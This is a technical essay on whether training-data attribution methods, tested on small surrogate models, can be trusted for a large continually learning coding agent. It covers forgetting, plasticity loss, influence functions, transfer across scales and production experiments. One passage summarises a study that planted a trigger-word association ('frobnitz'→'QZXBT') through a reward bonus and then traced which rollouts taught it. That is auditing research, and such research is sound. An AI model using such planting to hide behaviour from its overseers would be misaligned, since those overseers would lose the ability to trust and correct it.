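A learner can stop showing a behaviour long before it loses the knowledge behind it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then continued training on sequences that used only some of the rules. In one version, they removed half the rules, and the removed rules soon went from about half of those the models used in their own output to almost none. The models could still interpret these rules when they appeared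 earlier in a sequence, and their internal representations of the rules decayed only after orders of magnitude more updates. A model trained on two languages and then on one of them showed a similar pattern.

Suppose the editing agent's requests switch from Python to Rust, and its Python habits disappear from its replies. Removing the old Python sessions would then have no visible effect. If Python requests returned, the surviving representations might let the old habits come back quickly, and the effect of those sessions would reappear. This is an inference, but it is a good reason to include conditions that go away and later return in the experiment.

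The two timescales also make it harder to compensate for a short run by raising the learning rate, because no single rate shortens both by the right amount. Luo and colleagues found that the time to suppress the behaviour was proportional to $1/\eta$, while the time to lose the representations was proportional to $1/\eta^2$. If the run were a tenth as long and the learning rate ten times higher, the behaviour would disappear ten times sooner, as intended, but the representations would decay a hundred times sooner, which is ten times too early.

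Forgetting can also differ in how many items cause it. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* distinguishes collision, in which a few updates conflict strongly with existing behaviour, from erosion, in which many weak conflicts add up. In one example of erosion, training on worked solutions to maths problems made models less likely to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. Leaving out the training tokens that conflicted most with the model's predictions protected general abilities but did little to stop this drift. Since erosion needs many updates, a short surrogate run would probably contain mostly collisions, and its results would overrate methods that are good at finding a few influential sessions.

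It isn't clear whether a small learner forgets more than a large one. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that training on some of the old data alongside the new greatly reduces forgetting, but only in a model with enough capacity. This suggests that small surrogates may forget too much, though most of the paper's experiments used models with at most 46 million weights and a single new task. But *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which forgetting got worse as models grew. An operator therefore has no standard correction for size and should measure how effects fade at each surrogate size.

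### Learners that become harder to teach

A learner may also gradually lose its ability to learn from new data (loss of plasticity). A session in the second year might then change the learner less than an identical session in the first week. A surrogate that imitated only the first weeks would overestimate the influence of recent data relative to old data, which is the opposite of the error in the 1% example.

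Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the embedding table. The models cycled through eight languages, training on 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After every cycle, a copy of each model trained on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, to test its plasticity, or how quickly it could still learn. Plasticity began to fall after the first cycle in the models with 5 million and 12 million weights, and after the seventh in the model with 83 million. Three of the smaller models also trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages and eventually lost plasticity too, so changing data can't be the only cause.

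Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a power law to the onset of the decline:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\, P^{0.83}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of weights and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline starts. With the unrounded exponent, 0.8269, a model with 160 million weights would start to decline after about 79 blocks, or nearly 400 billion tokens. If each of the editing agent's 20,000 sessions had 1,000 tokens, they would total only 20 million tokens, far short of that point.

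When learning starts to slow depends heavily on the data stream and the test, though. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, a language model trained on about 100 million tokens of medical text adapted more and more slowly to tasks in maths, coding and general question answering, but showed no comparable slowdown on medical text. An operator could test for this by taking copies of the surrogate at several points in the stream, training each copy on the same unfamiliar sessions, and comparing how much they learn.

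Whether the data change abruptly or gradually also matters. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) repeatedly gave a small network new random labels for the same pictures of digits. Its accuracy on the training pictures fell from 100% to chance after 50 abrupt changes. When they blended each set of labels into the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect throughout, and larger steps gave worse results.

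Those random labels are an extreme change in the desired response, while the inputs stay the same. When Liu and Mou changed the inputs instead, by shuffling the pixels of handwritten characters, test accuracy fell by only about 10% over 100 tasks. The two experiments used different pictures and different measures of accuracy, so comparing them doesn't show which type of change is worse, but the contrast is large enough to justify testing both on a surrogate.

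### When the same data first help and later hinder

An item's effect can reverse even if the data never change. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, a paper they later revised, study this with the Bayesian influence function. It replaces the single trained network with a probability distribution over weights, $w$, in which weights that fit the data better are more probable:

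$$p_\beta(w) \propto \varphi(w)\, \exp\Big(-\sum_i \beta_i\, \ell_i(w)\Big).$$

Here $\ell_i(w)$ is the loss on item $i$, $\beta_i$ is the emphasis on that item (normally 1), and $\varphi(w)$ is the probability of the weights before any data. Raising $\beta_i$ slightly makes weights with a low loss on item $i$ more probable. The resulting rate of change in the average loss on a query $j$ is the influence:

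$$\text{BIF}(i,j) = \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\ell_j]}{\partial \beta_i} = -\,\text{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j).$$

If weights that give a low loss on item $i$ also tend to give a low loss on the query, the covariance is positive and the influence is negative, so a negative influence means that the item helps. To estimate the covariance, Lee and colleagues start from a saved checkpoint, sample nearby weights by taking noisy training steps, and record how the two losses vary together. The calculation needs no Hessian and no converged model, so it works at any point in training.

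Now suppose that the distribution is moving from one solution, $U$, to another, $V$, and currently gives them probabilities $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$. The covariance splits into three parts:

$$\text{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j) = \pi_U\, \text{Cov}_U + \pi_V\, \text{Cov}_V + \pi_U\, \pi_V\, \Delta_i\, \Delta_j.$$

The first two terms are the covariances within each solution. In the third, $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are the differences between the two solutions' average losses on the item and on the query. This term is largest when the solutions are equally probable and vanishes when either has probability one.

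For example, suppose the covariance within each solution is $-0.02$, which makes the item slightly harmful, and the move from $U$ to $V$ cuts the loss on the item by 0.6 and on the query by 0.5. When each solution has half the probability, the third part is $0.25 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.075$. The total covariance is then 0.055, so the item is helpful. Once $V$ has 99% of the probability, the third part falls to 0.003 and the item is slightly harmful again. The change in sign can also be permanent if the covariances within the two solutions have opposite signs.

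Ordinary training produces one set of weights at a time, not a distribution, and Lee and colleagues call the link between the two the main gap in their theory. The experiments therefore matter more than the derivation.

In one experiment, a tiny linear network learned to list the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. It first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then one mammal from another. While it was separating animals from plants, the dog example helped it learn about the sparrow, because both are animals. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, the dog example made it harder to learn about the sparrow.

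Retraining without the dog example and comparing losses throughout training gave a similar pattern, which confirms that the reversal is real in this network. The agreement is weaker evidence that the Bayesian influence function is accurate, because the published comparison used the sampling settings that best matched the retraining results.

Lee and colleagues also removed the dog example for only 100 passes over the data at a time. Removing it around pass 3,000 harmed learning about the cat most, while removing it around pass 6,000 helped most. The critical period for the sparrow came earlier. They measured the losses only during each removal, so this test shows when the dog example had an immediate effect, not how it affected the finished network.

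The evidence from language models is more mixed. In Pythia-14M, a small language model, the estimated influence between opening and closing brackets was helpful very early in training and then reversed, but nobody checked this by retraining. A separate experiment changed the training of a transformer with 3 million parameters. For a window of 500 of the 15,000 steps, it gave four times the usual weight to induction patterns, in which a pair of tokens repeats earlier text. When the window started at step 4,000 or 5,000, the extra weight sped up the development of the mechanism that continues such patterns, but in the earliest windows it delayed or prevented that development.

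That result is the clearest example here of a brief, early change in the data having a lasting effect, but each window seems to have been run only once. All the runs shared the same initial weights and data order, which rules out some causes of variation, but even a trivial change can make two training runs diverge. Running several seeds per window would show how much of the difference came from the timing.

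Reversals can cause problems for attribution methods that add up an item's effects over training. Lee and colleagues point out that in TracIn and Source, a helpful contribution from one stage could cancel a harmful one from another. The total might still be right for the final model. But an operator who wants to know how a habit began could miss a session that started it and later helped to suppress it, because the session's total could be near zero. The operator should therefore include the point when the habit first appeared among the delays used to score each method.

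### Conditions the surrogate should cover

These mechanisms suggest a set of streams for the editing agent, each with 20,000 sessions except the last:

| Condition | Stream | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No drift | The same mix of requests throughout | Changes in influence that come from the learner alone |
| Slow drift | Python gives way to Rust over the whole stream | Whether old sessions keep their influence as similar ones become rare |
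| Fast drift | The same shift over 2,000 sessions | Whether the ranking of the methods depends on the speed of change |
| Abrupt change | A complete switch at session 10,000 | Strong conflicts between old and new lessons |
| Recurring conditions | Python and Rust alternate every 2,500 sessions | Whether effects that seemed to have gone come back |
| Longer run | 200,000 sessions, with and without drift | Slow forgetting, erosion and loss of plasticity |

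The operator should repeat the drifting streams with a change in the desired response, for example with users gradually coming to prefer a plan before an edit. Whether drift is fast or slow depends on how quickly effects fade. A shift that takes 125 updates is slow if most effects disappear within 10 updates, but fast if they last for 1,000. The operator should be able to measure from production logs how quickly the real mix of requests has changed, and can then test both slower and faster drift.

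Longer runs take a lot of compute but are feasible. At the speed X recorded for a model with 160 million weights, a run of 200,000 sessions would take about an hour, so 100 runs would take about four days on one GPU. With so few runs, it makes sense to remove large groups of sessions of different ages and use the shorter streams for finer comparisons.

### Scoring old data separately

A single LDS for the whole stream can be high even if a method fails on all the old data. In a stream of ten windows, for example, each window might have half the effect of the one after it. If a coin flip decides whether to keep each window in each rerun, a window's contribution to the variation between reruns is proportional to the square of its effect. The newest window then accounts for 75% of the variation, and the newest two for 94%.

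A method that predicted the newest two windows perfectly and gave the other eight a score of zero would reach a correlation of 0.97 with the measured behaviour. A method that got the size of every effect right but the sign wrong for all eight older windows would still reach 0.88. These are ordinary correlations, but rank correlations should be similar. An operator who trusted the second method because of its high correlation, and deleted old sessions to weaken a habit, would strengthen the habit instead.

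To prevent this, the operator can divide the sessions into bands by age, remove random groups from one band at a time, and compute a separate LDS for each band. Removing older sessions usually has a smaller effect, so seed noise caps the LDS of older bands at a lower level, and the operator has to estimate each band's cap separately. If no removal from a band has a measurable effect, that band's LDS is meaningless, but the reruns can still show that a method is wrong to predict a large effect there.

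## How much trust in a method can be carried over to the production system?

Suppose Source predicts retraining effects best on the editing agent, in every age band and on every stream. The operator wants to use it to find out which of last year's sessions taught the production system a habit. Nobody can rerun that system to check the answer, so the case for believing it rests on four premises:

1. The operator measured the retraining effects on the surrogates accurately.
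2. Source predicted those effects.
3. The production system shares the features on which Source's error depends.
4. Nothing absent from the surrogates reverses the result.

If all four premises are true, Source's error in production should be about the same as on the surrogates. An operator who is 90% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be about 66% sure of all four.

### Measuring the effects and predicting them

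Accurate measurement requires complete records, enough seeds and a control that removes similar data. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples introduced the link, and reinforcement learning then strengthened it by giving a bonus to some replies that contained QZXBT. Retraining without the replies that received the bonus reduced how often the model gave this answer by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Leaving out the same number of other replies changed nothing. The bonus was clearly a cause, but a single run could have put its effect at 15 points or at 35.

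Faulty runs can also look normal. One of Nautiyal's runs had silently resumed from an interrupted attempt and mixed checkpoints from two runs. It would have passed a simple test of whether the model had trained, but checking the starting state and the number of replies revealed the fault.

The operator also has to be clear about what each removal takes away. *D'BEAST* (2026) replays a driving agent's log exactly and can remove either a whole update or only the penalty for a bad event. For the editing agent, removing a harsh penalty is a different change from removing the whole session, and a method may predict the effect of one well and the other badly.

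A method can also appear to work because its scores follow something else, such as gradient size. Nautiyal used several gradient methods, including versions of TracIn and TRAK, to look for the boosted replies. With one gradient per training step, the methods found these replies at more than four times the rate expected by chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size, without reference to QZXBT, did about as well, and beat every other method on two of the three seeds. The training algorithm compares replies to the same prompt and learns nothing from a prompt whose replies all earn the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, which made the gradients larger.

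When Nautiyal scored replies individually and corrected for their fluency, the results varied between seeds and between two samples of replies from the same trained model. One sample scored 0.624, clearly above the chance level of 0.5, and the other scored 0.526, which could easily have been chance. These tests measure whether a method finds planted replies, not whether it predicts retraining effects, but gradient size could also inflate an LDS. The operator should therefore add gradient size to the baselines of age and text search, and require a method to beat all of them on several seeds.

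A successful test also supports the method only for the question that the operator tested. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computed exact effects in a simple classifier, which ruled out approximation error. Ranking the training items by their effect on the classifier's loss gave a significantly different order from ranking them by their effect on its raw output for a class. The ranking after one training step was also almost unrelated to the ranking after the model had settled at a new optimum. Evidence that Source predicts the log probability of a question is therefore weak evidence that it predicts how often the agent asks one, and even weaker evidence that it predicts a different habit.

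### What the method's error depends on

The operator has to know which features are relevant before showing that the production system shares them. Earlier experiments suggest several, including how fast effects fade, where the system stores what it learns and how its data drift. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, identify another, the number of weights per training item. Influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing data when a model has roughly as many weights as training items, or more. The editing agent has 8,000 weights per session, and a production model with 160 billion weights and two billion sessions would have 80 per session. Both are well within the range where underestimation is likely, but the errors could still differ in size.

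The size of the removal matters too, as it did for MAGIC. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions ranked items less accurately as the change in an item's weight grew.

The method may also have to change. A gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so storing one for every training item soon becomes impossible. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) could therefore compare only two attribution methods on models with billions of weights. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) made a compressed version of influence functions work on models with up to 70 billion weights, and describes how keeping more of each gradient in such methods improves attribution but takes more storage and memory. An operator who needs a compressed method in production should test that version on the surrogates. Even then, 10,000 numbers per session might be enough to summarise a small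 model's gradients but not a large model's.

The hardest premise to support is that nothing absent from the surrogates reverses the result. The operator can list every known difference, add as many as possible to the surrogates, and explain why each of the others should be harmless. Users' reactions are one example. Liu and colleagues found that ignoring the shift in later data made almost no difference over two rounds of training, but they call it an open question when that shift becomes dominant. If every surrogate had a short run and users who barely reacted, a method that ignores reactions would do best on all of them, and adding more such surrogates would not reveal the mistake.

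### When a result may move between settings

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they apply a trial's results to a different population. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observe that the literature on this problem consists mostly of "threats", or ways the transfer could fail. It rarely states the assumptions that would justify a transfer, perhaps because stating them invites criticism.

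Their remedy is a selection diagram. Arrows show what causes what in both populations, and an extra node points to each variable whose mechanism might differ between them. Leaving out that node means assuming the variable's mechanism is the same in both.

In one of their examples, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If age is the only difference that matters, they can reweight the results for each age group $z$:

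$$P^*(y \mid \text{do}(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid \text{do}(x), z)\, P^*(z).$$

Here $\text{do}(x)$ means that the researchers assign treatment $x$, $y$ is the outcome, and the star marks New York. The effect in each age group comes from the trial, and only the mix of ages comes from New York.

For attribution, $x$ could be the method, $y$ its error and $z$ the age of the sessions. Suppose Source's average error on the surrogates is 2 percentage points for groups of recent sessions and 6 points for groups of old ones. If half the tests involve old sessions, the overall average is 4 points. If 90% of the operator's questions in production are about old sessions, the formula gives an average error of $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 6 = 5.6$ points.

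This calculation assumes that sessions of the same age produce the same error in both systems. Pearl and Bareinboim show how such an assumption can fail, using an example in which language skill stands in for age and has no effect on the treatment itself. If New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, people with equal skill in the two cities have different ages, so the results for each skill level don't transfer. Similarly, the number of updates since a session stands in for how much of its effect remains. A hundred updates might erase most of a session's effect in the surrogate and very little of it in production. Grouping sessions by how far their effects have faded would be better, but in production the operator can measure this only for recent data.

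Model size is a more basic difficulty, because Source might be less accurate on a larger model in ways that nobody can specify. An accurate diagram therefore needs a node pointing directly at the error. No reweighting can then justify the transfer, because the operator can't observe the error in production. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) extends the test to any selection diagram, but the user still has to know where the nodes belong.

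Pearl and Bareinboim note that stronger assumptions, such as that a relationship always runs in one direction, can permit more transfers. The operator might assume that Source's error changes slowly and smoothly with size, and can test this on surrogates of several sizes, though not at the size of the production system.

### Predicting surrogates that nobody has used

A family of surrogates can provide a stricter test than one surrogate scored many times. The operator could build the editing agent at 160 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion weights, in two network designs, and run each version on streams with no drift, slow drift and recurring conditions. That makes 18 surrogates. The test then has four steps:

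1. Hold back all six surrogates of the largest size and the four smaller ones with recurring conditions.
2. Tune the methods on the remaining eight and choose one.
3. Write down the score expected on each held-back surrogate, with a margin of error, and the result that would count as a failure.
4. Score the methods on the held-back surrogates and compare.

The operator should then repeat the exercise, holding back one network design. Holding back the largest size is better than holding back surrogates at random, because the production system lies beyond the tested range and a random choice would mostly test predictions inside it. At the speeds X recorded, 500 runs of each surrogate would take about 180 days on one GPU, or nine days on 20, not counting the simulated users.

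One objection is that once surrogates are used to pick the winning method, developers will tune their methods to them. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a similar problem in medicine. Once researchers treat cholesterol as a stand-in for heart disease, drug makers rush to sell products that lower it. This changes people's cholesterol levels and how those levels respond to treatment, so researchers have to reassess what a drug does for heart disease. Held-back surrogates catch such tuning only if nobody has seen them. As soon as a developer changes a method in response to their results, they become part of the tuning set and the operator needs new ones. Fresh streams are easy to generate, but they may share a flaw in the user simulator that a method already exploits. At least one held-back surrogate should therefore use a simulator built by somebody else.

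No published study seems to have chosen an attribution method on small continual learners and then tested it against retraining on a larger one. Liu and colleagues came closest when they tested RL-IF on simulated robots and then used its simpler version on a language model. But on the language model they switched to a faster approximation of the Hessian and judged the method by training speed, without measuring retraining effects. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* checks its scores on attribution benchmarks before using them to choose training data, but those benchmarks measure how well a method finds related examples.

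*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) transfers the scores themselves. It uses influence rankings from a model with 1 billion weights to choose which training examples to rewrite for three other models, some of them much larger or from different families. Rewriting based on the transferred rankings was sometimes more effective than rewriting based on each model's own ranking, and sometimes less. The paper calls the question of when such rankings transfer an open problem.

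### Two methods whose scores may cross

Even an unbroken record on held-back surrogates can mislead. Here are invented scores for two methods at three sizes:

| Weights | LDS of method A | LDS of method B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 160 million | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 1.6 billion | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

Method A scores highest at every size tested. An operator who held back the largest size could draw a line through A's first two scores and predict the third exactly, at 0.34. But if the same line continued to 16 billion weights, A would score 0.26 and B would lead with 0.33. At 160 billion, A would fall to 0.18.

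Such reversals may happen in practice. *Influcoder* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a method based on a model's internal activations can beat influence-based data selection at larger scales, though that finding is about choosing useful data, not predicting the effects of retraining.

Still, three points aren't enough to justify choosing B. Suppose each score has a standard error of 0.03. If the errors are independent and both trends are straight lines, B's projected lead of 0.07 at 16 billion weights has a 95% margin of error of about 0.13, so A could easily be ahead.

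The trend might not be a straight line either. A's true scores could be 0.50, 0.40 and 0.36, all within 0.02 of the measured ones. The drop between sizes would then shrink from 0.10 to 0.04. If it kept shrinking by the same factor, A would level off just above 0.33 and never fall behind B. This curve fits the three measurements almost as well as the line does, so choosing between them would require a theory of why A gets worse.

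Adding a fourth size would therefore be more useful than running more tests at the first three. The operator can also look for the cause of the decline. If A compresses every gradient to the same length, compressing them less might restore its score at 1.6 billion weights. Until then, the evidence supports A only within the tested range, and doesn't support either method beyond it.

### Experiments on the production system

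Some checks are still possible in production. The operator can copy a checkpoint from two days ago and rerun the ten or so updates since then on the recorded data, leaving out one group of sessions. The difference between this rerun and one that leaves out nothing is the group's log replay effect, which the operator can use to score attribution methods. On Composer's schedule, testing 50 groups would take about 500 updates, more than a quarter of the number it runs in a year. The groups also have to be large. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* points out that each item contributes less as the training data grow, so removing a few barely changes the model.

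The operator can also withhold new interactions from updates. For example, they could pick a class of interaction at random, such as sessions that ended in a timeout, and flip a coin each day to decide whether the updates will use it. If the agent's rate of questions rises more on days when the updates include timeouts, training on those sessions is making it ask more. All users still share one version of the agent. However, an effect that takes several days to appear or fade will blur the comparison. Randomizing by week instead would help, but three months contain only about 12 weeks.

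The operator can detect recollection effects by randomly splitting users into two halves. It starts two copies of the agent from the same checkpoint, withholds timeouts from one, and lets each copy serve and learn from its own half. The result includes how users react as the copies diverge.

| Check | What it reveals | Why it misses old data |
|---|---|---|
| Forking a recent checkpoint | Log replay effects of sessions since the checkpoint | Both reruns start with the older lessons already learned |
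| Withholding a random class | What new sessions of that class teach the current model | Similar sessions may have taught an earlier model something else |
| Randomised groups of users | Recollection effects over the length of the trial | Both copies inherit everything before the trial |

An operator who kept a checkpoint from a year ago could fork that instead, but each rerun would repeat about 1,750 updates and need a full year of logs. Reweighting the logs doesn't avoid the problem because its errors multiply over a long history.

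Interference between users complicates the last check. Two programmers on the same project may use different copies, and one will then edit code that the other's copy wrote. Assigning whole companies to one copy prevents most of this but makes the measurements less precise. With 50 programmers per company and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' behaviour, 10,000 users provide as much information as about 2,900 independent ones.

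Each half of the trial contains only one learner, a deeper problem that more users don't solve. Random variation in training would make the two copies differ somewhat even if they learned from equivalent data. To separate this variation from the effect of timeouts, the operator needs several copies in each half. Each copy then gets less feedback, which is a problem for a system that needs batches as large as Composer's.

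Trials with users also require consent, since some people will receive a worse product. The operator should tell users that versions differ and let them decline before random assignment, because people who leave later may make the groups less comparable. Users who have refused to let the company train on their data can't take part, so the results may not apply to them. Withholding data can also do harm, for example if an agent that stopped learning from rejections started making reckless edits, so the operator needs to set a level of harm at which the trial ends.

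### Is the argument circular?

A critic could say that the operator assumes what needs proving, which is that the surrogates resemble production in the relevant ways. Nobody sees the true effects of old data in production, so there may seem to be no evidence for this claim.

The argument would be circular if the operator relied on Source's production scores to establish that resemblance, for instance by using Source to show that old sessions fade at the same rate in both systems. The evidence described here doesn't depend on trusting Source in production, because results from a held-back surrogate or a fork of the production system can contradict its predictions. If Source predicts the effects of ten-update-old sessions well on the surrogates but badly on the forks, the operator has good reason to reject it. The operator can also compare how fast effects fade over those ten updates without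 using any attribution method.

But the critic is right about old data, because success on recent sessions only indirectly supports Source's scores on sessions from a year ago. If those scores are wrong, later observations are unlikely to reveal it. An operator should therefore require stronger evidence before acting on them, particularly if the action is hard to undo.

### What a report should state

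An attribution report should contain enough detail for a reader to see which premises it relies on. For the editing agent's larger counterpart, the main entries might look like this, with invented figures:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The change in the log probability of a question, over 300 risky requests, if one customer's sessions had zero weight and all later data stayed as recorded |
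| Range tested | Surrogates with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, two network designs, three kinds of drift and up to 12,500 updates |
| Error by data age | On held-back surrogates, 10% of the measured effect for sessions under 100 updates old, and 40% for sessions 100 to 1,000 updates old |
| No attribution | Sessions more than 1,000 updates old, customers with missing logs, and predicted effects smaller than the usual variation between seeds |

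The entry for the range tested should also give the size of the production system, so that readers can see how far the conclusion extends beyond the evidence. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions on small GPT-2 models, sets a good example by giving its range of training text, 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and stating that it is unclear whether the patterns hold at larger scale or in other architectures.

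Under Nautiyal's checklist, a report should also state whether the method beat a ranking by gradient size, how many seeds and samples of replies the tests used, and whether the recorded gradients covered the weights involved in the behaviour. An early version of Nautiyal's software kept only the first 65,536 numbers of each gradient and missed the trigger words entirely.

The operator should fix the conditions for withholding an attribution before looking at the production scores, because it would otherwise be easy to relax them to get a convenient answer. The operator should also test these conditions on the held-back surrogates. The report should give the share of questions that the conditions exclude, because a method that gave no attribution for any hard question could have a very low error but be of little use.
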